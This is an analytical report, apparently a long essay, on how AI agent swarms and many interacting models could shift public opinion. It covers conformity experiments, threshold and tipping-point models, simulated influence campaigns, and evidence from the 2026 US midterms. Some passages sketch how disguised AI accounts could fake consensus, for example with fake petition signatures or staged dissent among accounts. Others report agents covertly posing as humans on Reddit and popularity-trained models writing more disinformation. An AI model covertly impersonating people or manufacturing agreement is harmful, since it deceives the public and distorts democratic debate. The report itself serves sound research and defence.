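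When the agents took the participant's side, five agents made opinions more extreme than three did. A single agent's effect was in between and not clearly different from either, so here too the effect did not consistently grow with the number of agents.

Participants did not report more informational influence from larger groups or find those groups' arguments more accurate. They knew they were talking to AI and may have assumed that all the agents drew on the same data. If so, they were right not to treat the agents' agreement as independent evidence.

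Knowing that the advisers are AI doesn't always have this effect. Tsuchiya and Baba asked people to make 50 predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants made a first guess, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time. People changed their answers more often when the AIs on a panel agreed with each other, but larger panels had no clear effect. The table shows the results for three AIs.

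| Prediction | Switched to the panel's answer: all three agreed | Switched: one dissented | Kept a correct answer when the panel was wrong: all three agreed | Kept it: one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Second date | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

When one AI disagreed with the others, people were much more willing to stick to a correct answer. The researchers did not randomize when the AIs agreed, so the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways. It was also sensible to follow agreement, since AIs that reach the same answer in different ways are more likely to be right. A swarm would exploit people's habit of trusting agreement, but its agents would not have reached their answer in different ways.

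One participant wrote that after repeated disagreement "the majority seemed more correct", which describes informational influence. The two studies' results probably differ partly because Tsuchiya and Baba asked questions with right answers, while Song and colleagues asked about social issues, on which people may not think there is a right answer.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tested both kinds of question. Their 127 participants had four rounds of group chat with three agents, which behaved in one of three ways:

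- In majority groups, all three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- In minority groups, one agent opposed the participant and the other two gave support.
- In shifting groups, the chat began with one opponent, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and furthest in the majority groups, and least in the minority groups. Opposition from all three agents also quickly made people more confident. Confidence rose later in the shifting groups, but ended clearly higher than in the minority groups. Watching others change their minds may feel like watching evidence build up, even when nobody has learned anything new. On questions about values, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

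The opinion-change figures count movement in either direction, so they include people whose views hardened against the agents. A measure that accounted for direction showed a weaker difference between the majority and shifting groups (p = 0.052, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). Participants' written comments afterwards confirm that some resisted. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordination and held their original view more firmly. Some also dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the lone dissenter more seriously because it seemed independent.

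That last reaction suggests that a swarm might be more persuasive if a few accounts argued among themselves and one slowly won the others over than if they all attacked the tram at once. This idea fits both the calculation above and the comments in Lee and Lee's experiment, but nobody has tested it with a disguised swarm.

Disguising agents as people probably makes them much more influential. If people discount five chatbots because they expect them to share a source, five apparent neighbours should have more influence, both as evidence and as a group worth fitting in with. None of the three experiments compared labelled agents with disguised ones, so the size of the difference is unknown. Tsuchiya and Baba gave some of their AIs a more human-like manner and found no increase in conformity on average, but participants still knew that these were AIs.

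The Reddit experiment shows that covert agents can keep up a disguise for months. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the agents' comments, notes that moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended. However, the experiment measured how persuasive individual comments were and did not test whether several fake accounts persuade better by backing each other up.

### From a few voices to everyone

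Agreement can also spread, because each person who joins in adds a voice for others to notice. The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out a simple model of this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person does. At that number, the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the costs for that person.

Suppose 100 residents are deciding whether to sign a petition against the tram, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 signs without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one signature and signs, the person with threshold 2 then sees two signatures and signs, and so on until all 100 have signed.

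If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still sign, but nobody would be willing to be second, and the petition would end with one name. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a survey of the two groups would show almost identical opinions about trams.

A swarm could fill that gap with one fake signature. The second group would then see two names, so the two people with threshold 2 would sign, and everyone else would follow. In the model, the real agreement this produces would last even if the organisers later found and deleted the fake, because each of the 100 real people would still see 99 other names.

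However, this result depends heavily on the group's exact thresholds. If everyone except the first person had a threshold of 40, 30 fake signatures would achieve nothing. An operator can't see people's thresholds, although agents that tested many approaches might find a group that was ready to move. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) also found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. A single fake signature is decisive only when people follow their thresholds exactly. Otherwise, a resident who needs two signatures may sometimes sign after seeing one, and the petition then spreads without any fakes.

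Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea on people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They put 194 volunteers into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members paired off at random and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who used a different name and never switched.

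When these confederates made up less than a quarter of the group, they failed, and on average only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name at the end. When they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent of the others switched every time. The confederates failed in one group and succeeded in another that had just one more of them.

Earlier theoretical estimates of the tipping point ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. Centola and colleagues explain their result with a model in which people pick the name that would have earned them the most in their recent rounds. A participant who remembers roughly the last 12 rounds switches once enough of them have involved the new name. People with shorter memories would switch sooner. The researchers stress that 25 per cent is not universal, and that attachment to an old habit would make it harder to change, though only slightly in their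 model.

On a forum with 3,000 real members, the thousand tram accounts would make up a quarter of the total. The comparison is weak because people on a forum do not meet each other at random, so the swarm's share of what they read matters more than its share of accounts. A thousand accounts that post all day could supply far more than a quarter of that reading, or almost none if nobody follows them.

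The other reason is that the players had no stake in which name won. The face had no correct name, and the only goal was to match a partner. An official doesn't earn money by agreeing with the last person they met, and may care whether the tram would help the city. The experiment is therefore better evidence about conventions, such as which words or insults a forum tolerates, than about beliefs on matters of fact. Chen and colleagues used a similar pairing game with mixed groups of people and AI agents, but their agents weren't trying to promote anything.

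A swarm that misleads the people who report public opinion may not need to persuade a quarter of the public. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues consider this risk in Africa, where the International Telecommunication Union estimated that 36 per cent of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025. Journalists, civil servants, politicians and religious leaders are more likely than most to be online. If they mistake false agreement on a forum for national opinion, it can reach everyone else through radio programmes and conversation, and by then any sign of its origin has probably gone. An online correction may never reach those listeners. However, people who are offline hear the story from someone they know, and that person may have good reason to doubt it. This is a forecast based on how news travels in such places, and no one has yet traced a swarm's message all the way from a forum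 to people who are offline.

### What simulated swarms can show

Researchers can't ethically test a malicious swarm on real people, so some use simulated populations. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social media platform populated by language-model agents. In the main runs, 10,000 "civilians" posted and read while 1,000 campaign accounts, guided by a hidden manager, tried to change their opinions. The campaigns promoted eating insects and trust in Russia, or tried to lower trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and compared it with the same population without the campaign accounts.

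All three opinions moved in the intended direction. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns added 0.13 points for trust in Russia, 0.13 for eating insects and 0.34 for distrust of institutions. To interpret these numbers, it helps to know how a civilian's opinion changes. Each time a civilian sees a relevant post, a language model rates the post, and the software applies a fixed rule:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's openness × a weight for repetition × a rate for the topic × direction × the rater's confidence

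Olejnik and colleagues chose this rule in advance, and it tends to move opinions the campaign's way once the campaign's posts reach civilians and the rater finds them persuasive. They state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

The rule also ignores how many different people seem to agree, which is the main thing a swarm is supposed to influence. Seeing the same post again has less effect, but ten differently worded posts from ten campaign accounts add ten changes, as if the posts were independent. The simulated civilians make the trusting official's mistake by design. They also can't feel outnumbered or become suspicious when too many strangers say the same thing.

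Such a simulation is still useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies. For example, trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose by the same amount, even though civilians wrote roughly three times as many posts about Russia as about eating insects. At least in the model, the amount of conversation about a topic is a poor guide to how far opinions have moved. The researchers also ran a version with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts, so the software can handle a campaign of that size. Defenders could use recorded campaigns like these to test their detectors, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues recommend.

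Researchers have also used simulations to test how much organisation a swarm needs. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which ten agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 simulated users. Some campaign agents knew only their goal, others also knew who their teammates were, and a third set also held regular meetings to vote on strategy. Agents that only knew their teammates coordinated almost as well as those that also held meetings. Knowing their teammates raised the share of their reposts that went to one another from 82 to 96 per cent, and meetings did not raise it further. Simulated users reposted each campaign message 0.75 times on average when the agents knew only their goal, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates, and 1.19 times when they also held meetings.

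An operator might therefore need to do little more than give the agents a goal and a list of names. But the agents in this simulation were bad at hiding. Their posts scored about 0.9 on a measure of similarity where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users' posts. The agents' score rose slightly as they became better organised, which made them more like the older bot networks that platforms already know how to find. Orlando and colleagues had not told the agents to disguise what they were doing, so the agents might have managed it if asked.

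## How many agents can shift beliefs without a common plan

Many interacting agents can push people in one direction even when nobody directs the group. For example, several unconnected AI tools might all describe a tram line mainly in terms of cost. The tools may run on similar models, which learned from much the same text and have similar biases. Another possible cause is that posts about cost get more replies than posts about journey times, so software that copies the previous week's most successful posts writes more about cost.

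### How alike different models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 70 language models on open-ended questions. Different models often wrote very similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the researchers described the results as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

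*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found a different pattern. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and a weaver in only 13.6 per cent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Other images included glaciers and candles. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 subjects tested.

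They also questioned the original study's measure of similarity, which treated a score above 0.8 for a pair of texts as a sign of convergence. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that answer the same question with different ideas also score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. But neither team asked people for metaphors, and people might choose rivers just as often.

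Models from different companies therefore often give the same answer by default, but they can give others. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied. Residents who ask about the tram will probably get the default answer, though they may well get a different one if they ask for an unusual view.

### Leanings that appear only in groups

Agents can also develop a common preference that none of them shows alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game like the one Centola and colleagues used with people. The agents chose from a list of ten letters instead of naming a face. Randomly paired agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five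 games, and nobody told them they belonged to a group. The whole group still settled on one letter with all four models tested.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when single agents had no detectable preference. In a version with only Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game and 56.3 per cent in their third, because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After two failed matches, agents that had played M and then Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each extra M also made M more likely to match in later games, so the small difference grew. Testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias.

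Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may be reproducing the game's expected ending from their training text. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models played as if they faced a single opponent. Repeating the first successful letter is sensible against one opponent, but in a group it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. Familiarity with the game also doesn't determine which letter wins. This is a good defence of the experiment, but the objection matters less for an ecology of agents, because models that agree due to shared training text still give their users the same answers.

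Larger groups are more predictable. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had agents choose between two words. They found that beyond a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word from a given pair. That size varied from two agents to about 10,000. Interaction could also reverse the agents' individual preference. Single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

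Choosing a matching word is still a long way from holding an opinion. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, came closer by giving agents 100 pairs of opposing positions, many of them political. They repeatedly picked one of 50 agents, told it what all the others supported, and asked for its own choice. For almost every model and topic, one formula described the probability *P* that the agent would support the first position:

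*P* = ½ × [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the first position's lead, from −1 if nobody supports it to 1 if everybody does. *h* is the model's own lean, and *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose all the agents lean slightly towards the tram (*h* = 0.1) and follow the majority fairly strongly (*β* = 2), but only 10 per cent of them currently support it, so *m* is −0.8. The formula gives each agent a 6 per cent chance of supporting the tram, so support shrinks even though every agent leans towards it. With a stronger lean of 0.5, the chance is 23 per cent, and support grows until nearly everyone supports the tram.

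Both outcomes occurred in the experiment. Groups running on the model Gemma 3 always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever their starting point. They also always moved to gender self-identification when they began evenly split between it and classification by biological sex. But when about 90 per cent of a group began in favour of classification by biological sex, virtually every group stayed with that view. According to the formula, a group can get stuck against its own lean on 60 per cent of the topics for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT.

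A group of agents can also keep a new opinion after whatever caused the shift is gone. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back when the added agents left. The researchers caused this shift deliberately, but a news story that briefly filled the forums with complaints about trams might have the same effect on agents that read them. Real groups may be less likely to get locked into an opinion this way, because their agents rarely see a complete count of everyone's views and don't all run on one model.

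### People and agents in one group

Chen and colleagues ran a description game that shows what can happen when people join in. Each group of 24 players spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape. Software paired them at random each round. Each player wrote one English sentence, then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money for higher scores. They knew a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were.

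The table shows how similar the players' sentences were in the last round.

| Agents | People | Share of agents | Similarity | Compared with people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0% | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 21 | 12.5% | 0.75 | 8% higher |
| 8 | 16 | 33.3% | 0.53 | 23% lower |
| 12 | 12 | 50% | 0.59 | 15% lower |
| 18 | 6 | 75% | 0.73 | 4% higher |

Three agents seemed to help people agree, perhaps because they adapted to the people's wording. With eight or twelve agents, people adopted the agents' language more than the agents adopted theirs, but neither side adapted enough for the group to agree. With 18 agents, agreement recovered, but in the agents' language. The final descriptions with three agents mostly compared the shape to something in the real world, scoring 0.80 out of 1 on a measure of such comparisons, compared with 0.05 with 18 agents.

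Before the first round, the agents' descriptions were already far more alike than the people's, so anyone who met several agents kept reading much the same sentence. The agents also changed their wording less than people did as the game went on.

To test the role of persistence, Chen and colleagues told the AI agents, which made up a third of the group, to stick to their own wording. Agreement fell by another 10 per cent, but the agents gained more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions. Telling them to copy their partners reduced that influence and left agreement about the same. With a weaker model that couldn't keep its descriptions consistent, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

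The agents didn't need to win people over. In a questionnaire afterwards, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents. But people there were less happy with the final description than people in the group with three agents, so they had apparently conformed to wording they did not much like.

That last finding comes from only six people, and each row of the table describes a single group. Because players influence one another, 24 players in one group provide much less evidence than 24 separate people would. In the naming game, identical groups of agents often ended up with different letters, so some of the differences between the rows could be due to who happened to meet whom. The experiment also used only one shape and one family of models. It suggests that more agents can first help, then disrupt,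 then take over a group's agreement, but the percentages at which this happens are very uncertain.

It is even weaker evidence about politics or values because the players, like those in the experiment by Centola and colleagues, had no stake in which description won. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) gave agents a reason to disagree. In their game, 36 agents had to agree on red or blue. Half would receive 20 pence for red and 15 for blue, and the other half the reverse, but no agent would receive anything unless all 36 agreed.

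Six openly available models agreed in only 165 of 2,160 games (7.6 per cent). ChatGPT 5.6-sol did much better, agreeing in 129 of 180, but it never succeeded when the agents formed tight cliques and could not send messages. The game was also harder in other ways, since most agents saw only their neighbours' choices and a single holdout could prevent agreement. Still, these results give little reason to expect quick agreement among agents acting for a bus company, a tram builder and a residents' association, which have far more than five pence at stake.

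### Messages that spread better

Selection can push an ecology in one direction even if its agents have little in common. Suppose that 1 per cent of the posts about the tram use a particular message, such as "your street will be next". In each cycle, people and agents look at earlier posts and write new ones, and this message leaves 5 per cent more copies than its rivals. Its odds, meaning its share divided by everyone else's, therefore grow by a factor of 1.05 per cycle. After 100 cycles:

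1/99 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.33, or a share of 57 per cent

The share is only about 10 per cent after 50 cycles, but reaches 94 per cent after 150. The calculation does not ask whether the message is true or whether anyone benefits from believing it. However, the takeover is this fast only under favourable assumptions:

- The advantage never shrinks, although people usually tire of a slogan. With an advantage of 1 per cent, the share after 100 cycles would be less than 3 per cent.
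- Cycles are short. If agents rewrite their posts every day, 100 cycles take about three months. If a campaign revises its leaflets once a month, they take more than eight years.
- Copies keep whatever made the message spread, and nobody removes them or invents a better rival.
- The message already has many copies. If a message starts with one copy, and each copy leads to 1.05 new ones on average with ordinary random variation, it dies out about nine times in ten.

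A 57 per cent share of posts does not mean that 57 per cent of people agree. Residents may repeat a slogan for fun, or read it a hundred times and still want the tram.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies whether messages become less truthful when developers select them for popularity. Two small language models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Another model, playing an audience of 20 people, chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each writing model on the winning messages and the audience's comments. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training.

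| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist language in campaign messages | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

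Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's headline figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's posts became more accurate. The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it could not return a falsely described product and leave a bad review, as real customers can. But the training did produce messages that appealed to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

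*The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) describes Digico, a simulation of selection across a whole platform. It contains ten "AIs" and twenty "humans", all small neural networks. Each has a belief, represented by a number from 0 to 9, and posts numbers for the others to see. Every 50 steps, the software changes the agents' posting strategies to favour those that got more views. The AIs differ from the humans only in the advantages the researchers give them, such as posting more often, adapting faster, getting more recommendations or never changing their beliefs.

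The AIs got about a third of the views, in line with their numbers, when they had none of these advantages, and up to 84 per cent when they had all of them. When all ten AIs permanently held belief 0, 48 per cent of the humans ended up with it, and adding the other advantages raised this only to 49 per cent. When the AIs had the other advantages but no fixed belief to promote, about 10 per cent of the humans held belief 0, as expected by chance with ten possible beliefs.

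In this model, faster posting and adaptation won attention, but changing beliefs took many agents that persistently promoted the same belief, as a swarm would. These results follow from rules the researchers chose, including the rule for how a "human" changes its mind. They are not evidence about people, but they show that dominating a platform and changing its users' beliefs need not go together.

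### Ideas that no longer depend on their holders

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the idea of selection to culture as a whole. By gradual disempowerment they mean that people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles, without any sudden seizure of power. The cultural part of the argument goes like this:

1. Beliefs and practices compete, and some spread better than others, whether or not they are good for people.
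2. Until now, they have needed people to keep them going. A belief that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be.
3. AI systems can increasingly create, choose and pass on ideas themselves, so an idea can survive even if the people who hold it do badly.
4. AI can also try out new versions much faster, which leaves people less time to learn which ones are dangerous.

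In the post *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit argues that an idea that spreads mainly between AIs could be arbitrarily bad for people. His contrasting example is a belief that spread between people. In 1856, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, some 40,000 people starved, and the belief did not outlast the disaster. Kulveit compares this to a virus that kills its hosts too quickly to spread. A virus that spreads mainly in another species can keep spreading however many humans it kills, and he argues that an idea that spreads mainly between AIs would be similar.

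The limit could weaken well before AI does all the copying. For example, a belief might spread 10 per cent better than its rivals if it were harmless, but harm people so badly that they pass it on only half as often. If people do all the copying, each copy produces 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 new copies for every one that a rival produces, and the belief dies out. If AIs do 90 per cent of the copying and the harm doesn't affect them, the figure is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and the belief gains ground.

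The examples so far are mostly harmless. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of instructions could then make another company's model behave like Sydney. In 2024, Google's AI recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea that came from an old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote an article about it, which AIs soon cited as a source for how much glue to use. In both cases, people did much of the spreading because they found the stories funny or alarming, so neither case shows that an idea can survive without human help.

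One reader of Kulveit's post pointed out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa, and that most of the world's ideas already spread without the Xhosa but don't evolve to harm them. The objection is fair because removing a limit on harm doesn't create a pressure towards it. Kulveit's argument needs such a pressure, and the post suggests one. Ideas that persuade people to spend money and effort on spreading them through AI would have an advantage over ideas that don't.

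Another reader complained that writing on gradual disempowerment is too abstract, and that the concrete mechanisms they could think of were either unconvincing or well known. Kulveit replied with a list. People might come to believe that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and give them resources, or that humans should "merge" with AI in a way that makes them puppets. They might retreat into machines that produce constant pleasure, accept ever tighter limits on their freedom for safety, or follow an ideology that claims to have solved morality.

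The reader found this useful but doubted that it was a special crisis, since people already waste resources in many ways. The list contains only harmful end states, with no account of which systems would write and repeat these ideas or why people would accept them. Selection could be part of the explanation, but the best evidence for it so far comes from advertising copy and simulations.

Social media platforms already spread ideas whether or not the people who believe them do well. One commenter who compared the threat to social media thought that mild versions were likely, but gave a catastrophic version only about a 10 per cent chance if people had trustworthy AI advisers. Others argued that people with money could keep harmful AI culture out of their lives unless AI became extraordinarily persuasive. One reply was that culture influences what people want to spend their money on. The philosopher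 Will MacAskill, for example, is not superhumanly persuasive, but his ideas have led many people to give away money and change careers. This is a good answer to the claim that only a superhuman persuader could redirect people's lives, but it doesn't show that the ideas that spread most widely will be harmful.

### Whether rival agents cancel out

If some agents oppose the tram and others support it, their effects might cancel out, depending on who hears them. Suppose one chatbot lowers support by five points among its users and another raises it by five among an equal number. The city's average doesn't change, but the two groups of users end up ten points further apart. If the chatbot that opposes the tram reaches 60 per cent of residents and the other only 20 per cent, the average falls by two points. The effects cancel within one person only if they listen to both chatbots and find them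 equally convincing.

Accidental slants can also cancel, but only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose that each assistant has the same number of users and shifts their opinion of the tram by about two points in one direction or the other. If *r* is the correlation between the slants of any two assistants, the typical shift in the average opinion with *n* assistants is:

2 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

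| Correlation between slants | Shift with 10 assistants | Shift with 1,000 assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.6 points | 0.06 points |
| 0.5 | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 1 (identical) | 2 points | 2 points |

Adding more assistants removes the part of the slant that varies independently between them but leaves the part they share. A thousand assistants that run on one company's model may therefore offer no more protection than one.

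The evidence on real models is mixed. Their shared preference for rivers suggests a positive correlation, but in Flint and colleagues' experiments, groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his". Neither result measures the correlation for political slants, and Flint and colleagues did not mix different models in one group. Personalisation could also make people's beliefs diverge. One commenter on Kulveit's post expected mass movements to become rarer as more people consume media that an AI made just for them.

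Rivals can cancel each other's effect on opinion and still share other effects. Two campaigns that train their models to win over the same voters may end up level in the polls while both tell more lies than before, as both of El and Zou's models did in the election task. Rivals can also take up attention without needing to agree with one another, as the AIs in Digico did when they took most of the views from the simulated humans. An official who spends the evening reading bots on both sides of the tram debate may keep the same opinion but have no time left to ring anyone who lives on the route.

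Competition could also make agents more honest. If the official can check a claim about the budget, each side has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the more accurate agent may gain trust. El and Zou's simulated voters could not check anything, and the official may have little way to check a claim about what the neighbours think.

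## What AI influence has achieved outside experiments

Leading AI models beat expert human persuaders in the laboratory, and political campaigns and intelligence agencies can now use them. If these results carry over, the effects should be visible in elections and on social media. Tadepalli looked for such effects in November 2026 and found no evidence of them. The search covered only direct argument and information, the kind of persuasion that the experiments measure. It excluded other kinds of influence, such as an AI controlling what a platform recommends.

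### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms, the American elections held halfway through a president's term, spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting AI-generated ads as campaigns did in 2024, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The multiple is so large mostly because campaigns spent so little in 2024, no more than about $62,000 by this count.

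Tadepalli traces the $187 million to a group of academics who track American political advertising. For the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), they looked for AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for on-screen disclaimers and watching for AI images. They had found 33 by May and 164 by September. The true number is almost certainly higher, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and 69 per cent of the advertisements they found had none. However, the count includes advertisements whose makers only used AI to enhance them.

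In September, Republican candidates and their supporters accounted for 80 per cent of these advertisements and 83 per cent of the spending. By the end, their share was about 90 per cent, measured by number of advertisements in Deck and by spending in Tadepalli. Total spending on political advertising for the cycle passed $7 billion in October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The known AI advertisements therefore made up less than 3 per cent of that spending.

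Republicans lost heavily. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat despite being among the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, videos that show people saying or doing things they never did. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists said afterwards that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertising. They may be right, but they had just spent a lot of money on a new tool, which gave them a reason to blame inexperience.

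Even if these advertisements failed completely, we could infer little about the experimental results, because the largest effects in the experiments came from conversation. An AI advertisement is usually an ordinary advertisement that was cheaper to make. It can't answer an objection or give a doubtful viewer many more facts, and a person may have written every word of it.

### Chatbots that text voters

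Some campaigns came much closer to the experiments by having chatbots text with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who used one while running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided and invited them to question a virtual assistant. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

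| Who sent the texts | Share of people who replied | Share of those who kept talking |
|---|---|---|
| The group supporting Taylor in Wisconsin | About 0.9% | – |
| One midterm campaign, cited by Tadepalli from CBS News | 1.7% | 10–20%, for an hour or more |
| Clients of Vector Political | 5–10% | 10–20%, for ten or more texts |

The highest reply rate comes from a partner in Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, interviewed in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. The partner also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is only about one conversation per hundred texts. The reply rate and this ratio could both be correct if each person received several texts.

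The 1.7 per cent reply rate measures the campaigns' reach rather than the chatbots' persuasiveness, though Tadepalli takes it as a sign that the chatbots didn't work. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that in almost all cases a person writes the first text, and the AI takes over only when somebody answers. So most of the people who ignored these campaigns were ignoring a message from a human, and the AI never had a chance to persuade them.

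A calculation shows how little even an excellent chatbot could do under these conditions. Suppose that a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7 per cent reply. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, conversations with AI raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points. If the texts won votes at the same rate among everyone who replied, the campaign would gain:

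1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.20 = 3,400 votes

That is about a third of one per cent of the people it texted. If the chatbot influenced only those who stayed for a long conversation, the gain would be between 340 and 680 votes. That could decide a very close race but would go unnoticed in an ordinary one. Taylor won by a wide margin, so the Wisconsin result doesn't show whether the chatbot helped. To find out, a campaign would have to withhold the texts from a random group of voters and compare the two groups afterwards.

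### What the polls can show

Tadepalli finds the evidence from opinion polls the most compelling. The argument goes like this:

1. If AI messages changed minds, there would be a late swing towards the party that sent most of them.
2. The polls would miss part of that swing.
3. Republicans paid for most of the AI advertisements, so they should have done better than the polls predicted.
4. In fact, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

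The second step is doubtful because the advertisements didn't all come late. Campaigns had spent about $20 million on them by May, and an October poll would include anyone the advertisements had won over by then. Only a change after the last poll would appear as a polling error.

The third step assumes that little else made the results differ from the polls. Pollsters can misjudge who will vote or fail to reach one party's supporters. Ordinary advertising also shifted in the last weeks, and in the second half of October Democrats and their allies paid for 93 per cent of the Senate advertising in Georgia and 84 per cent in North Carolina. If AI advertisements had gained Republicans half a point and everything else had gained Democrats four and a half, the polls would have been wrong by the same four points.

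The Republicans' AI advertisements might also have moved voters towards the Democrats. In October, Democrats were telling voters that the advertisements showed a party that didn't care about the truth, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). If that message worked, the advertisements caused some of the Democrats' gain.

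The polls are evidence against a very large effect. If an AI campaign had moved voters by ten points just before the election, Republicans would probably have outperformed their polls despite everything else. But the polls can't distinguish a small effect from none. They also don't test the ability the experiments measured, because hardly any of the AI spending went on conversation.

### Influence operations before and after chatbots

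Covert influence operations are a different test because the people who run them can lie without worrying about a candidate's reputation. The best-studied example from before chatbots is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans on Twitter before the 2016 presidential election. Eady and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to what appeared in their Twitter feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to the Russian accounts, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

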